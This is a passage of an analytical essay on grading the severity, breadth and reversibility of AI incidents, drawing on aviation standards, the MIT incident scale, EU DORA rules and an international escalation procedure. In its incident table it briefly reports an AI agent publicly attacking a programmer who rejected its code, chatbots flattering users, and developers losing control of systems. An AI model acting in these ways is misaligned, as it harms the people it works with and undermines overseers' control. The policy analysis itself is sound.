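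The permitted probability falls by a factor of about 100 from each class to the next. This gives the steps between classes a numerical size, which the military and car classes lack. If the aim is for each class to contribute about the same risk, the FAA is treating a catastrophic failure as about 100 times as bad as a hazardous one. But the FAA doesn't say this, and it calls the figures guidelines, so the ratio is only weak evidence of how much worse it considers a catastrophic failure.

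The International Federation of Airworthiness explains how the figure of one in a billion was calculated. The target for all systems together was less than one accident per 10 million flight hours. A large aircraft has perhaps 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, and dividing the target by 100 gives one in a billion per flight hour for each. A fleet that flies 100 million hours in total then has about a one in ten chance of ever seeing a given catastrophic failure. The FAA also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however unlikely it is.

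AI developers can't simply copy aviation's number, because it depends on a fairly complete list of the ways an aircraft can kill people, and nobody has such a list for a general-purpose chatbot. The structure is easier to borrow. A developer could state the likelihood it is prepared to accept for each severity level.

### The AI scales

The MIT AI Incident Tracker grades harm on a five-level scale in 13 categories. Ten of them come from the AI harm taxonomy of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which sorts harms by kind. An earlier version of the tracker added quantifiable criteria for grading those harms. The other three categories are newer: psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's ability to know what is true), and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

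*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) introduced the scale. The levels rank incidents within a category, and the paper does not claim that the levels are equivalent across categories. A 3 for privacy is worse than a 2 for privacy, but it may or may not be as bad as a 3 for physical harm.

Saeri and colleagues adapted the same ten-category scale for their Delphi study, and they needed more from it. Because each expert rated a whole risk at once, such as fraud or loss of privacy, whatever kinds of harm it might cause, a level had to mean roughly the same thing in every column. Half of the ten columns are shown here:

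| Level | Physical harm | Direct financial loss | Human and civil rights | Privacy | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor inconveniences at most | Contained breach of basic data at most | Slight irregularities or limited misinformation at most |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Significant to severe restrictions on thousands of people | Breach of identifiable data on up to 1,000 people | Election interference and widespread misinformation |
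| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Major to widespread violations, affecting thousands | Breach of identifiable data on up to 1 million people | Systematic voter suppression, weakened institutions |
| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Systematic violations or near-total suppression, affecting hundreds of thousands to millions | Breach affecting over 1 million people, up to a collapse of privacy across society | Institutions break down and authoritarians take over |
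| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Complete abolition of rights, up to a global catastrophe | Total surveillance state, or global loss of privacy | Global collapse of democracy, or permanent authoritarian rule |

The other five columns cover infrastructure, property, the environment, toxic content and differential treatment.

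The money column has a gap between levels 4 and 5, so a loss of $50 billion is too big for one and too small for the other. Level 5 (catastrophic) originally started at $10 billion, but the six experts who tried out the scale found that too low, since some of the risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. Saeri and colleagues raised the lower limit to $100 billion, which also matched other work on global catastrophes, but left level 4 as it was. They decided against adding a sixth level because it would have made the survey more tiring, but they could have closed the gap by extending level 4 to $100 billion. The property damage column has the same gap.

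The change also shows that the anchor gives an amount but no time period, so raters have to decide for themselves whether to add up the years. Many small frauds that together cost $10 billion a year would total $50 billion over the study's five years, which is as much as a single attack might cost in a day.

### Do the anchors match?

At level 3, the table puts a data breach affecting up to a million people alongside 1 to 99 casualties. Whether the two are equally bad depends on what leaks. A breach that reveals the new addresses of 2,000 people who have fled violent partners could easily be as bad as several deaths, and might cause them. If a breach reveals the email addresses of 900,000 supermarket customers, hardly anyone would think it as bad as 50 deaths. Both breaches are level 3 because the anchor is based on how many people's data leaked, not on how sensitive the data is. It therefore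 measures breadth but leaves out most of the intensity.

The physical column has the opposite fault at the lower levels. Severe injuries without a death are level 2, whether they happen to one person or to 50,000, so a single death is rated higher than 50,000 severe injuries. The Delphi scale has no column for psychological harm, but if an assessor counted the lasting mental illness in Case B as an injury, the harm to its 50,000 people would also be level 2.

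The harms grouped at level 4 are even less alike. They include a leak of 1.1 million names and phone numbers, an authoritarian takeover and the deaths of half a million people. Level 4 also includes the extinction of species, the environmental column's example of irreversible habitat damage. Bostrom's grid, by contrast, put the loss of one species of beetle among the harms that people barely notice.

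Comparing deaths with money gives a more precise test. At the boundary between levels 3 and 4, 100 deaths correspond to $100 million, or $1 million per death. At the top of level 4, a million deaths correspond to $10 billion, or $10,000 per death. At the bottom of level 5, the figure rises again to $100,000 per death. MIL-STD-882E puts one death in the same category as a loss of $10 million. At that rate, a million deaths would correspond to $10 trillion.

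Nobody meant these figures as prices for human lives, and harms in the same category needn't be equally bad. But if the implied amount of money per death falls by a factor of 100 within one level, the grades can't be based on a consistent view of how deaths compare with money. In practice, financial losses reach the top level much more easily than deaths do.

One expert, for example, doubted that modest precautions could keep the worldwide cost of biased AI decisions below $20 billion a year. Over five years that is $100 billion, the threshold for catastrophic losses. Yet the discrimination column reserves level 5 for systemic oppression on a global scale, which is far worse than biased hiring and lending software wasting a lot of money.

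The same event can also fall at different levels in different columns. Widespread misinformation campaigns are level 2 under democratic norms, while nationwide disinformation is an example of level 4 under toxic content. This would be fine if raters graded each column separately, since the same campaign can do different amounts of damage to different things. But Saeri and colleagues asked for one overall judgement, and the table has no rule for which column takes priority.

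They suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might belong with more than 100 million deaths rather than more than 1 million, and they ask how many deaths would equal systematic voter suppression. They also suspect that some experts concentrated on whichever harm was easiest to quantify, such as financial loss. They think fixing the anchors would take a separate Delphi study of the scale. That seems right. As the scale stands, their severity scores are more reliable for comparing two risks that mostly kill people than for comparing a risk that kills people with one that erodes privacy.

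### What equal steps hide

In the money column, each of the middle levels covers a factor of 100, although the five levels appear evenly spaced. A loss of $110 million and a loss of $9 billion both get a 4, even though the second is about 80 times as large. A bank that cut its potential loss from $9 billion to $110 million would therefore keep the same grade, while one that cut it from $110 million to $90 million would drop a level.

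Averaging severity levels can hide large differences in expected loss. A risk that is certain to cost $10 million (level 3) has an average severity of 3. So does a risk that is equally likely to cost $1,000 (level 1) or $1 trillion (level 5), but its expected loss is about $500 billion, compared with $10 million for the first.

Small differences in average severity can also represent large differences in harm. The experts in the Delphi study thought pragmatic precautions would lower the average severity of a typical risk by 0.44 points on a five-point scale. If each point represented a factor of 100, as in the middle of the money column, a typical loss would be about eight times smaller (100 to the power of 0.44 is about 7.6). No such conversion works for deaths, because the steps in that column are so unequal.

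Wide levels are hard to avoid when one scale has to run from a bruise to human extinction. Even if each of five levels covered a factor of ten, the scale would only run from one death to 100,000. But an assessor can easily write the estimate next to the grade, as in "level 4, about 3,000 deaths", which preserves most of the detail lost in grading.

### Rules for a good anchor

Anchors should be observable, meaning that two people with the same evidence should agree on whether a case meets them. "At least three people in hospital" is observable, but "systemic discrimination" isn't unless someone defines it. Mylius found that the tracker's automated ratings differed from human ones more often in the qualitative categories than in the quantitative ones, as one would expect if vague wording caused some of the disagreement.

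Severity levels defined by numbers also need a baseline. One of the Delphi experts asked whether to count all the harm from an AI system or only the harm beyond what would have happened without it. The expert gave the example of a formula that estimates kidney function badly for some groups of patients, some of whom then miss out on transplants and die. If the alternative is a blood test that those patients couldn't afford, the formula may have caused fewer extra deaths than a simple count would include. Similarly, an assessor can't tell from Case A's anchor for financial loss whether money that the state repays after three months counts as lost.

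**Exclusive.** A case should fit only one level in each column. In the Delphi scale's column for differential treatment, level 2 runs up to "systemic" discrimination and level 3 up to "institutionalized". A hiring tool that turns down qualified women across a whole industry could fit either level. The rights column has the same weakness, because levels 2 and 3 both refer to "thousands" of people and differ only in their adjectives. The levels can keep adjectives as labels, but there has to be a countable difference between them.

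**The levels should be complete**, so that every realistic case fits somewhere. The missing $50 billion breaks this rule. Saeri and colleagues also broke it when they asked about harm to AI systems, because the scale had no column for it and they told experts to adapt the one for human rights. The experts found this difficult, and the study left the results out of its main charts. A complete scale also needs a level for no harm, as the car and aviation classes have. The MIT tracker's "negligible" level includes incidents with no reported harm of the kind being rated, so a count of negligible harms mixes small injuries with no injuries.

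To meet these three rules, an assessor could rewrite level 3 of the rights column as "between 1,000 and 99,999 people unlawfully lose income, housing, work or liberty for at least 30 days". An audit or a court could establish whether that happened, and the 20,000 people in Case A clearly qualify. Level 4 could then start at 100,000 people. Because the new wording already includes breadth and duration, a scheme that uses it shouldn't rate them separately.

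**Levels should be comparable across kinds of harm.** This is the hardest rule to follow. One method is to pick a reference column, such as deaths, and ask a varied group of people how many deaths would be as bad as each anchor in the other columns. The designers would then move the anchors until those on the same level got roughly similar answers. Some people will refuse to weigh votes against lives, and others will give answers that differ by a factor of a thousand. The designers should publish that spread, because it shows how much the comparison depends on who was asked.

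The alternative is to follow Mylius and claim no equivalence between kinds of harm. Each incident then gets a separate grade for each kind, and the scale can't rank a privacy breach against a fatal accident. This is probably the better choice for a database of incidents. But an organisation with one budget for both will still have to compare them, and it should state how it weighs one against the other rather than leave the weighting implicit in a table of anchors.

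## Counting the people affected

Many anchors specify how many people are affected. In the Delphi scale's privacy column, for example, a threshold of one million exposed people separates level 3 from level 4. Two assessors who agree on everything that happened can still put the same case on different sides of such a threshold, because "people affected" can be counted in several ways.

### Direct victims or everyone downstream

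In Case C, a cyberattack closes ten hospitals and 12 patients die. Suppose 4,000 others miss treatment and two million people live in the area the hospitals serve. The number affected is 10, 12, 4,000 or two million, depending on whether the assessor counts hospitals, deaths, people who missed treatment or everyone who had worse emergency cover for two days. Counts also vary widely for real attacks. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) mentions the SolarWinds hack, in which tampered updates to one company's software reached roughly 18,000 organisations. An assessor could count only the company as a victim, or all the organisations that received the updates.

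Counting more widely usually adds people who were harmed less severely. An assessor who pairs the worst intensity with the widest count will wrongly record Case C as "fatal, 2 million people". It's safer to list each group with its own intensity: 12 people died, 4,000 missed treatment and 2 million had worse cover.

The count also needs a rule about whom to exclude. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) makes banks, insurers and other financial firms report major computer failures. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024), which sets out the detailed rules, requires firms to count the clients who couldn't use the service or were otherwise harmed by the incident, plus any third parties whom the contract explicitly covers. If an outage hits 60,000 policyholders and each policy also covers a spouse, the insurer counts 120,000 people, which exceeds a threshold of 100,000.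 Relatives who aren't on the policy don't count, however badly the outage affects them. This rule is somewhat arbitrary, but two people applying it should get the same number.

A similar rule for Case A would count the claimants and any dependants listed on their claims. On the rewritten rights anchor, level 3 covers 1,000 to 99,999 people, so the 20,000 claimants alone put the case at level 3. If the benefit is for large families and each claim lists four dependants, the count is 100,000 and the case rises to level 4.

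### Absolute numbers or shares

An incident meets DORA's client threshold if it affects more than 10% of the clients using the service, or more than 100,000 of them. A bank with 5,000 clients therefore meets it at 501 people, and a bank with 20 million meets it at 100,001, about 0.5% of its clients. If the threshold used only the absolute number, the small bank could never meet it, and if it used only the percentage, the large bank could cut off 1.9 million people without meeting it.

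A small percentage of a large user base can be a lot of people. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* goes through the estimates that accompanied OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Gomez and colleagues cite 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, which is about 560,000 of 800 million people. They describe this figure as including suicidal thinking, but it covers only psychosis and mania. A separate 0.15%, or 1.2 million people, showed signs of planning or intending suicide. Only about 0.01% of *messages* showed signs of psychosis or mania, so a company that reports by message instead of by user gets a percentage about a seventh as large from the same conversations.

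For most harms, the severity grade should use the absolute number of people affected. The 50,000 people in Case B would be just as ill if the chatbot had 5 million users instead of 500 million. Their share of all users, 1 in 10,000, is the likelihood that a given user is harmed, which belongs elsewhere in the record.

The grade should reflect the share of a group affected when the harm is to the group as a whole. If faulty software removes 5,000 people from an electoral roll of 50 million, the loss of 0.01% of voters is unlikely to change a national result. Removing 5,000 of a town's 8,000 voters could easily decide who governs the town.

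### One event or every event with the same cause

Suppose a flaw in an AI assistant leaks customer data from 12 companies, exposing 100,000 different people at each. Each leak is level 3 (substantial) on the Delphi scale, but together they expose 1.2 million people, which is level 4 (severe). A database that lists the leaks separately will show 12 substantial incidents and no severe ones.

Gomez and colleagues note that a database can record the same facts as one serious incident or as ten thousand minor ones. To limit this, the AI Incident Database, a large public collection, records one incident for each distinct failure and attaches notable individual cases as "variants". Definitions of an incident also differ. The OECD's includes a "series of events", according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), but both databases used in *A Closer Look at the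 Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) define an incident as a single event, and one of them, the AIAAIC repository, requires it to be sudden. Harms that build up slowly, such as the declining value of human artists' work, are therefore unlikely to appear in either.

Under DORA, an incident normally counts as major if it affects a critical service and meets at least two of the regulation's thresholds. Under a European Commission rule, smaller incidents count as one major incident if they happen at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause and together meet these criteria. Firms must check for this monthly, although microenterprises and certain other firms are exempt.

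A hypothetical bank has 2 million clients. Its payment system fails for 30 hours in March, cutting off 60,000 of them, and the same fault cuts off 50,000 others for 30 hours in July. Each failure meets the 24-hour threshold for duration but not the threshold for clients. Together they affect 110,000 clients and meet both thresholds, so the bank has to report them. The Commission reasons that repeated failures with the same cause can reveal serious weaknesses in how a firm manages risk.

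This rule is clear enough to copy, but it adds up incidents only within one company. The 12 leaks in the earlier example would still count as 12 separate incidents, because each company checks only its own records.

### Testing ten AI incidents

Gomez and colleagues designed a procedure for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. It includes a step for grouping incidents across companies. They based it on AI laws and the incident rules of fields such as public health, banking and aviation. An assessor works through eight criteria in order and reaches one of three outcomes. *Escalate* means mobilising an international response, *alert* means providing information or support, and *discard* means taking no international action.

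| Criterion | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Did AI help to cause the incident? | Continue | Discard |
| 2. Is the AI system in scope? | Continue | Discard |
| 3. Did anyone get expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or steal a dangerous model's files, or has a developer lost control of a system? | Escalate | Continue |
| 4. Is the incident part of a wider pattern? | Grade the group as a whole | Grade the incident alone |
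| 5. Has harm in any one category reached level 4 or 5 on the MIT scale? | Escalate | Continue |
| 6. Does its spread across borders require international coordination? | Escalate | Continue |
| 7. Does irreversible harm have consequences abroad that require coordination? | Escalate | Continue |
| 8. Was it a near miss or hazard that may affect others? | Alert | Discard |

Under criterion 4, incidents form a group if they share a cause and happen close enough together in time. The limit is about 30 days for a technical cause, such as the same faulty model. It is about 60 days for a shared context, such as companion chatbots with a similar design, and about 90 days for a behaviour that arises independently in different models, such as flattering the user.

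The team then applied the criteria to ten documented incidents:

| Incident | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's coding agent to spy on infrastructure in several countries | Escalate | Severity |
| Users of X made sexualised deepfakes of real people with the chatbot Grok | Escalate | Spread across borders |
| Chatbot use was linked to psychosis, mania and suicidal thinking | Escalate | Spread across borders |
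| Russian military intelligence ran an influence campaign with AI-generated news | Escalate | Severity of the group |
| A Russian network planted propaganda online for AI models to learn from | Escalate | Severity |
| Researchers found an exposed database of access keys for AI agents | Alert | Near miss |
| An AI agent publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its code | Alert | Hazard |
| Indian police stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard | No confirmed AI role |
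| OpenAI did not alert police to a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI didn't cause the harm |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to choose targets in Gaza | Discard | Military exclusion |

(The planted propaganda is itself one part of the Russian influence campaign, so even the total of ten depends on where an incident ends.)

The procedure worked best for distinct, severe events where AI's role could be traced, such as the espionage. It handled near misses only through criterion 8, because the severity scale measures harm that has already happened. The exposed database rated 2 or 3, but could have reached 4 or 5 if criminals had found it before the researchers.

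The military targeting case was the most severe of the ten, with an estimated level of 5, but the test discarded it, which is odd because the published criteria don't exclude any field. Gomez and colleagues suggest a way to refer such cases elsewhere. They also changed some details of each incident to see what would alter the outcome. For instance, the ricin plot would go straight to escalation under criterion 3 if it were confirmed that AI had helped make the ricin.

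Gomez and colleagues' most important finding for counting victims is that assessors miss some harms if they judge one incident at a time. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports a 24-hour count by Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher. She found that Grok's account on X posted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour, or roughly 160,000 in total. Gomez and colleagues think a single image might rate 2 or 3. An assessor who grades each image alone will therefore record about 160,000 incidents, none severe enough to escalate. The same goes for chatbot conversations that each make a user slightly more deluded. Neither the AI Act nor California's SB 53 has a rule for adding such incidents together.

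Grouping them wasn't enough to fix the severity grade. According to the paper's discussion of the results, neither the deepfakes nor the psychological harm reached level 4 in any category, because the anchors for that level describe tangible losses and don't cover distress, dependence or lost dignity. Both scored 3 in several categories, but the scale has no way to combine those scores. They escalated only because they crossed borders. For the psychological harm, even the border crossing was partly inferred, since OpenAI's figure is a worldwide total and most of the confirmed cases come from American reporting.

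The paper isn't consistent about these grades, however. Elsewhere it gives the deepfakes as a group a 4 or 5, and the psychological harm a 4. Grading by intuition tends to produce such inconsistencies, because assessors can defend either number if no anchor describes the total.

Grouping does help with causation. Nobody can say whether a particular user would have become psychotic without the chatbot, but researchers can check whether psychosis is more common than normal after a certain type of conversation. Case B needs this kind of evidence because its 50,000 victims can be detected only as a difference between two rates.

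The time limits can also split a single campaign. Incidents in the Russian campaign stretched over years, and a gap longer than the limit breaks the chain. The procedure has no way to reopen it when new evidence connects the older incidents. DORA's six months would allow longer gaps, but any fixed limit will fail to link incidents if the attacker waits long enough between them.

A company can spot repeated faults in its own model, but only a central body that collects reports from many companies could find most of the other patterns. The US already has a similar system for suspected vaccine side effects, called VAERS. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) explains that the people who monitor VAERS look for harm across all the reports rather than in any single one. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) describes an algorithm that searches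 such reports for groups who suffer disproportionately. On real vaccine reports and mortgage decisions, it identified the right groups from relatively few reports.

### Standing conditions

A standing condition such as Case B has no separate incidents to add together. The criterion for cross-border spread handles such harms badly. A chatbot with users all over the world meets that criterion from the day someone first detects the harm until the chatbot is no longer in use. Officials can either keep the case escalated forever, which makes escalation meaningless, or close it, in which case nobody will notice when the harm gets worse.

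Gomez and colleagues propose watching for abnormal change instead. Banks already do this with fraud. They expect some every month, compare the amount with a baseline and escalate when losses exceed a tolerated level. For AI, companies would first have to agree on what to measure, then measure it continuously, and only then set the levels that trigger a report. The trigger could be a sudden spike, a sustained rise or a set rate in a vulnerable group.

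None of this exists yet, so each developer in effect sets its own baseline. OpenAI's figure is the 0.07% of weekly users. Anthropic studied 1.5 million conversations and found that fewer than 1 in 1,000 had severe potential to disempower the user, for example by distorting their sense of reality. The two rates can't be compared, because OpenAI counts people, Anthropic counts conversations, and they are looking for different harms. Anthropic also found that moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, which is the kind of change the proposal is meant to detect.

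If the baseline is a rate, the number of victims it allows grows with the number of users. Suppose that a regulator tolerates the rate in Case B, 1 in 10,000 users, and requires a report at 1.5 in 10,000. With 500 million users, it tolerates 50,000 victims and receives a report at 75,000. If the number of users doubles and the rate stays the same, it tolerates 100,000 victims.

A moving baseline is worse. If the regulator compares each quarter with the previous one and reacts only to rises above 10%, a rate that grows by 5% a quarter never triggers a report, even though after five years it is more than 2.6 times its starting level. A fixed baseline combined with a ceiling on the absolute number would catch both problems.

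Some harms shouldn't have a tolerated level. Gomez and Machado's *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* includes non-consensual deepfakes among the harms that need an acceptable baseline. For sexual images of children, it's hard to see how a regulator could defend any baseline above zero.

Tolerating a rate also doesn't make the harm less severe. The severity grade for Case B should cover all 50,000 people over a stated period, even in a year when nothing changes and no report is due.

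### Can many small harms outweigh one death?

Many schemes multiply severity by the number of people affected, or do something similar. Enough mild harms can then outweigh any grave one. For example, the harm to the 50,000 people in Case B could outweigh an AI system killing one person. Philosophers disagree about whether this is right.

*Full aggregation* adds up everyone's harm, so a milder harm can outweigh any more severe one if it affects enough people. Health researchers often do this by giving each condition a weight between 0 for full health and 1 for death, then multiplying it by the number of years the condition lasts. Suppose the person who dies loses 40 healthy years, and each user in Case B spends ten years in a condition with a weight of 0.1, equivalent to losing one healthy year. The users in Case B then lose 50,000 healthy years in total, as much as 1,250 such deaths. Their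 combined loss would outweigh the one death even if each user lost only the equivalent of eight healthy hours.

On this view, multiplying intensity by breadth is correct, provided the intensities are real quantities like these weights rather than ordinal grades.

T. M. Scanlon rejects this kind of adding in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He imagines a man called Jones, trapped in the transmitter room of a television station and receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him at once would interrupt a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks we should rescue Jones however many people are watching, because we have to be able to justify our choice to each person individually, and no viewer's complaint is nearly as serious as his. He still accepts counting people when the harms are equally serious, so he thinks it's right to save five lives rather than one.

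If so, a grader should set the grade by the worst harm to any individual and use the number of people affected only to break ties, instead of multiplying. One death then outranks Case B, and would do so even if Case B had 50 million victims, as long as none of them suffered anything as bad as death. The physical column of the Delphi scale works this way at its lower levels, where one death ranks above any number of severe injuries.

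Alastair Norcross defends full aggregation in *Comparing Harms* (1997) by pointing to speed limits. A lower limit would save lives, but most of us think it's fine to keep a higher one for convenience, which seems to mean that many small benefits can outweigh some deaths. The usual reply is that each driver accepts a tiny risk for a benefit, and nobody picks out a victim in advance. A chatbot company could say the same about Case B if its users knew about the risk. But that reply is about whether the risk is acceptable, not how bad the outcome is for the people who fall ill.

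Alex Voorhoeve takes a middle position, known as *limited aggregation*, in *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014). He thinks we should save many people from being permanently bedridden rather than one person from death, but that no number of very minor harms can outweigh a death. A smaller harm counts against a larger one only if it is serious enough by comparison, which he tests by asking whether someone could permissibly avoid the smaller harm rather than save a stranger from the larger one. Most of us would forgive someone for refusing to spend their life in bed to save a stranger's life, but not for refusing to put up with a headache.

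This makes the result for Case B depend on what "lasting worse mental health" means. Suppose 2,000 of the users develop severe chronic illness and the other 48,000 feel slightly low. A grader has to leave out the 48,000 but can multiply intensity by breadth for the 2,000, who probably outweigh the death.

I find this the most plausible of the three views, but it doesn't fit neatly on a severity scale.

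Suppose a million people who feel slightly low outweigh the 2,000 with severe illness, and the 2,000 outweigh one death. Any single score would then have to rank the million above the death, which limited aggregation rules out. Voorhoeve can accept the first two rankings without the third because, on his principle, whether a harm counts depends on which other harms are at stake in the choice. A severity scale can't, because it has to grade each case before anyone knows which others it will be compared with.

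A designer can avoid part of the problem by recording the number of people at each intensity, as in "2,000 severely ill, 48,000 slightly low", instead of multiplying number by intensity. They can then fix a cutoff in advance, add up only the harms above it, and use the milder ones to rank cases that have nothing worse. The drawback is that a harm just below the cutoff that affects a billion people ranks lower than a single case just above it. But if the separate counts are public, readers who favour full aggregation can still do the multiplication themselves.

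## Judging duration and reversibility

Duration here means how long a harm would last if nobody acted to end it. The payments in Case A restart after three months because officials notice the mistake. If nobody had noticed, the claimants would have gone without money indefinitely, so the harm counts as indefinite even though it lasted three months. An assessor who writes only "three months" treats the officials' alertness as a property of the software, and the next agency to buy it may be less alert. It's safer to record both facts, as in "lasted three months, would not have ended by itself".

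Duration also differs between victims of the same event. A claimant with savings recovers once the agency repays them, while one who lost their home may spend years in temporary housing. Assessors also need a rule for choosing the start date. Gomez and colleagues point out that the network behind the Russian propaganda campaign existed for years before AI amplified it. An assessor could measure duration from the first website, the first AI-written article or the first time a chatbot repeated one.

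*In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) sorts harms into three bands. Short-term harms are temporary with a good chance of recovery, medium-term harms last one to ten years and may be reversible, and long-term harms last for generations or forever. These bands mix duration with the chance of recovery. An assessor who wants bands can define them by time alone, such as under a week, under a year and under ten years, and judge recovery separately.

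### Four meanings of "reversible"

People who call a harm reversible may mean that it ends by itself, that someone can restore the earlier state, that someone can compensate the victims, or that society can still choose differently. A harm can be reversible in one of these senses but not in another.

Suppose a fake evacuation order, written and voiced by AI, sends a town's residents onto icy roads at night. The panic ends on its own by morning, but two people have died in crashes, so the harm is irreversible.

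In another case, a recruitment site's algorithm hides engineering jobs from women for six months. Once the company corrects it, women see the same adverts as men again. That doesn't make up for the jobs they missed in the meantime, and the company can't compensate them because it can't tell who would have applied.

People can also be compensated for a change and still lose the ability to choose differently later. For example, a government might replace its benefits staff with an AI system, give the staff generous redundancy payments and compensate everyone the system wrongs. Ten years later, voters might want people to make these decisions again, but find that nobody at the agency remembers how and that only the supplier can read the records.

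The ability to choose does not end a harm either. In Case B, a parliament could ban the chatbot tomorrow, but the 50,000 people would still be ill.

Human rights practice uses the criterion of irremediability and focuses mostly on restoring the victims, while existential risk studies focus mostly on society's ability to choose. The two groups will therefore give different answers if a scheme's only question is "is it reversible?"

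Khan and Prithula rank eleven kinds of harm by how irreversible they are. Environmental harm comes first, and financial and occupational harm comes last because restitution, insurance, welfare or a new job can repair most of it. A ranking of whole categories is a poor guide to single cases. It would put Case A at the reversible end before anyone asked about lost homes. It also rates damage to infrastructure as less reversible than physical and medical harm, although engineers can rebuild a bridge and nobody can revive the dead. (Part of the reason given is that a collapsing bridge may kill people, which is a physical harm.)

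How much reversibility should count is also a moral question. Khan and Prithula compare eleven ethical theories and find that reversibility matters a lot to utilitarians, who judge acts by their effects on total wellbeing. It matters much less to people who judge acts by duties or rights, since wrongly jailing someone violates their rights even if the state pays them afterwards. A designer can stay fairly neutral by letting restoration, but not compensation, lower the severity grade. This also stops a rich company from lowering its own grades by promising to pay.

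### Four layers of recovery

Gomez and colleagues split recovery into four layers, because an incident can be easy to stop and impossible to repair:

| Layer | Question | When assessors can usually answer |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | Can someone stop the process that does the harm? | Within hours |
| Control | Can the responsible organisation direct, change or shut down the system again? | Within days or weeks |
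| Technical state | Can someone recover the earlier model, data and system behaviour? | Within weeks or months |
| Societal state | Can trust, markets and democratic processes return to how they were? | Possibly not for years |

At each layer, assessors estimate D, the fraction of the change that nobody can reverse, from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (fully irreversible). If reversing the change is possible but far too slow or expensive, it counts as irreversible. Nobody knows D on the first day, so assessors base the first decision on the highest value consistent with the early reports and revise the estimate later.

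The test works well on a leak of model weights, the numbers a model learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. If thieves post a powerful model's weights online, the developer can fix its security but can't stop strangers from copying the file, so containment mostly fails. The developer can shut down only its own copy, so D for control is 1. Gomez and colleagues treat permanent loss of control as decisive and also set D to 1 at both later layers. If police instead seize the only stolen copy before anyone duplicates it, D could be close to 0 at every layer. On the day of the theft, nobody knows whether the stolen copy has been duplicated, so the worst case applies.

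The result for the technical layer is a little odd, since the developer's own model is undamaged, but the developer can't go back to being the only one who has it. D also leaves out the size of the change. If the stolen model is weaker than models anyone can already download, the leak is just as irreversible but hardly matters.

Case A does well on all four layers. Officials can switch the software off within hours, the agency still controls it, and backups let staff work out what the agency owes. Some people may trust the agency less, but probably not forever. Suppose, though, that 600 claimants lost their homes and 400 of them can't get a comparable one. None of the layers clearly covers these people, because the layers describe the system and society rather than individual victims. An assessor should add a fifth question about whether the victims themselves can return to how they were.

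The value of D depends on what it measures. D is 0 for the benefit payments, because the agency repaid everything, and 0.67 for the lost homes (400 out of 600). As a share of all 20,000 claimants, it is 0.02. All three values are correct, so an assessor who reports D has to say what it is a fraction of.

Gomez and colleagues also treat each layer as a precondition for the next. This fits a leak better than it fits Case A, where the agency could scrap the software, bring back human caseworkers and regain public trust without restoring the technical state.

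Many incidents allow only partial recovery. The Russian propaganda network publishes about 3.6 million articles a year for AI models to learn from. AI companies can block its websites, but the operators can create new ones. No single organisation controls all the models that have learned from the articles, and correcting them would require retraining across the industry. For such cases, Gomez and colleagues propose a *target state* at which officials consider the incident remedied, much as environmental regulators accept some remaining pollution on land intended for industry. D is then the harm that remains once the target state is reached.

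This is realistic, but someone has to choose the target. A rich country may consider a full clean-up affordable when a poorer one doesn't, and a country may accept contamination that also affects its neighbours. Officials should publish the remaining harm along with the target. Otherwise they can claim to have remedied an incident just by lowering their standards.

### What irreversibility adds to the size of a loss

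An irreversible harm calls for extra caution, even if it is no bigger than a reversible one, because it removes the chance to act on what people learn later. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, made this argument precise, as did the French economist Claude Henry in separate work that year. The standard example is a farmer deciding whether to clear a forest. Clearing it today rules out keeping it next year, whereas waiting leaves both choices open. Economists call the value of learning before an irreversible decision *quasi-option value*.

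The same reasoning applies to publishing a model's weights. Suppose that publishing a biology model would bring benefits worth 10 a year for two years. There is a 20% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case it would also do harm worth 80 in the second year. Tests that take a year will show for certain whether it is dangerous. The developer can publish now, never publish, or wait for the tests and then decide:

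| Choice | Year 1 | Year 2 if safe (80%) | Year 2 if dangerous (20%) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 10 | 10 | −70 | 4 |
| Never publish | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, then decide | 0 | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Publish now, if recall were possible | 10 | 10 | 0 | 18 |

Waiting is better than committing today to either option. It gives up a benefit of 10 in the first year but avoids a 20% chance of losing 70 in the second, which is an expected loss of 14. If the developer had to commit today, publishing would look right, because 4 is more than 0.

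The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, defines the term as how much more waiting is worth than the better of the two immediate commitments, which here is 8 − 4 = 4. Some economists use the term for the gain over never publishing, which is 8. The result doesn't depend on caution, because the developer picks the option with the highest expected value.

The last row shows the effect of irreversibility. A dangerous model that stayed public would do the same harm of 80, but publishing would be worth 18 instead of 4 if the developer could withdraw the model after the tests.

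This argument is about decisions, so it includes likelihoods, which don't belong in a severity grade. The grader only needs to record that nobody can recall the weights. Whoever makes the decision can then work out whether waiting is worthwhile.

### When waiting doesn't pay

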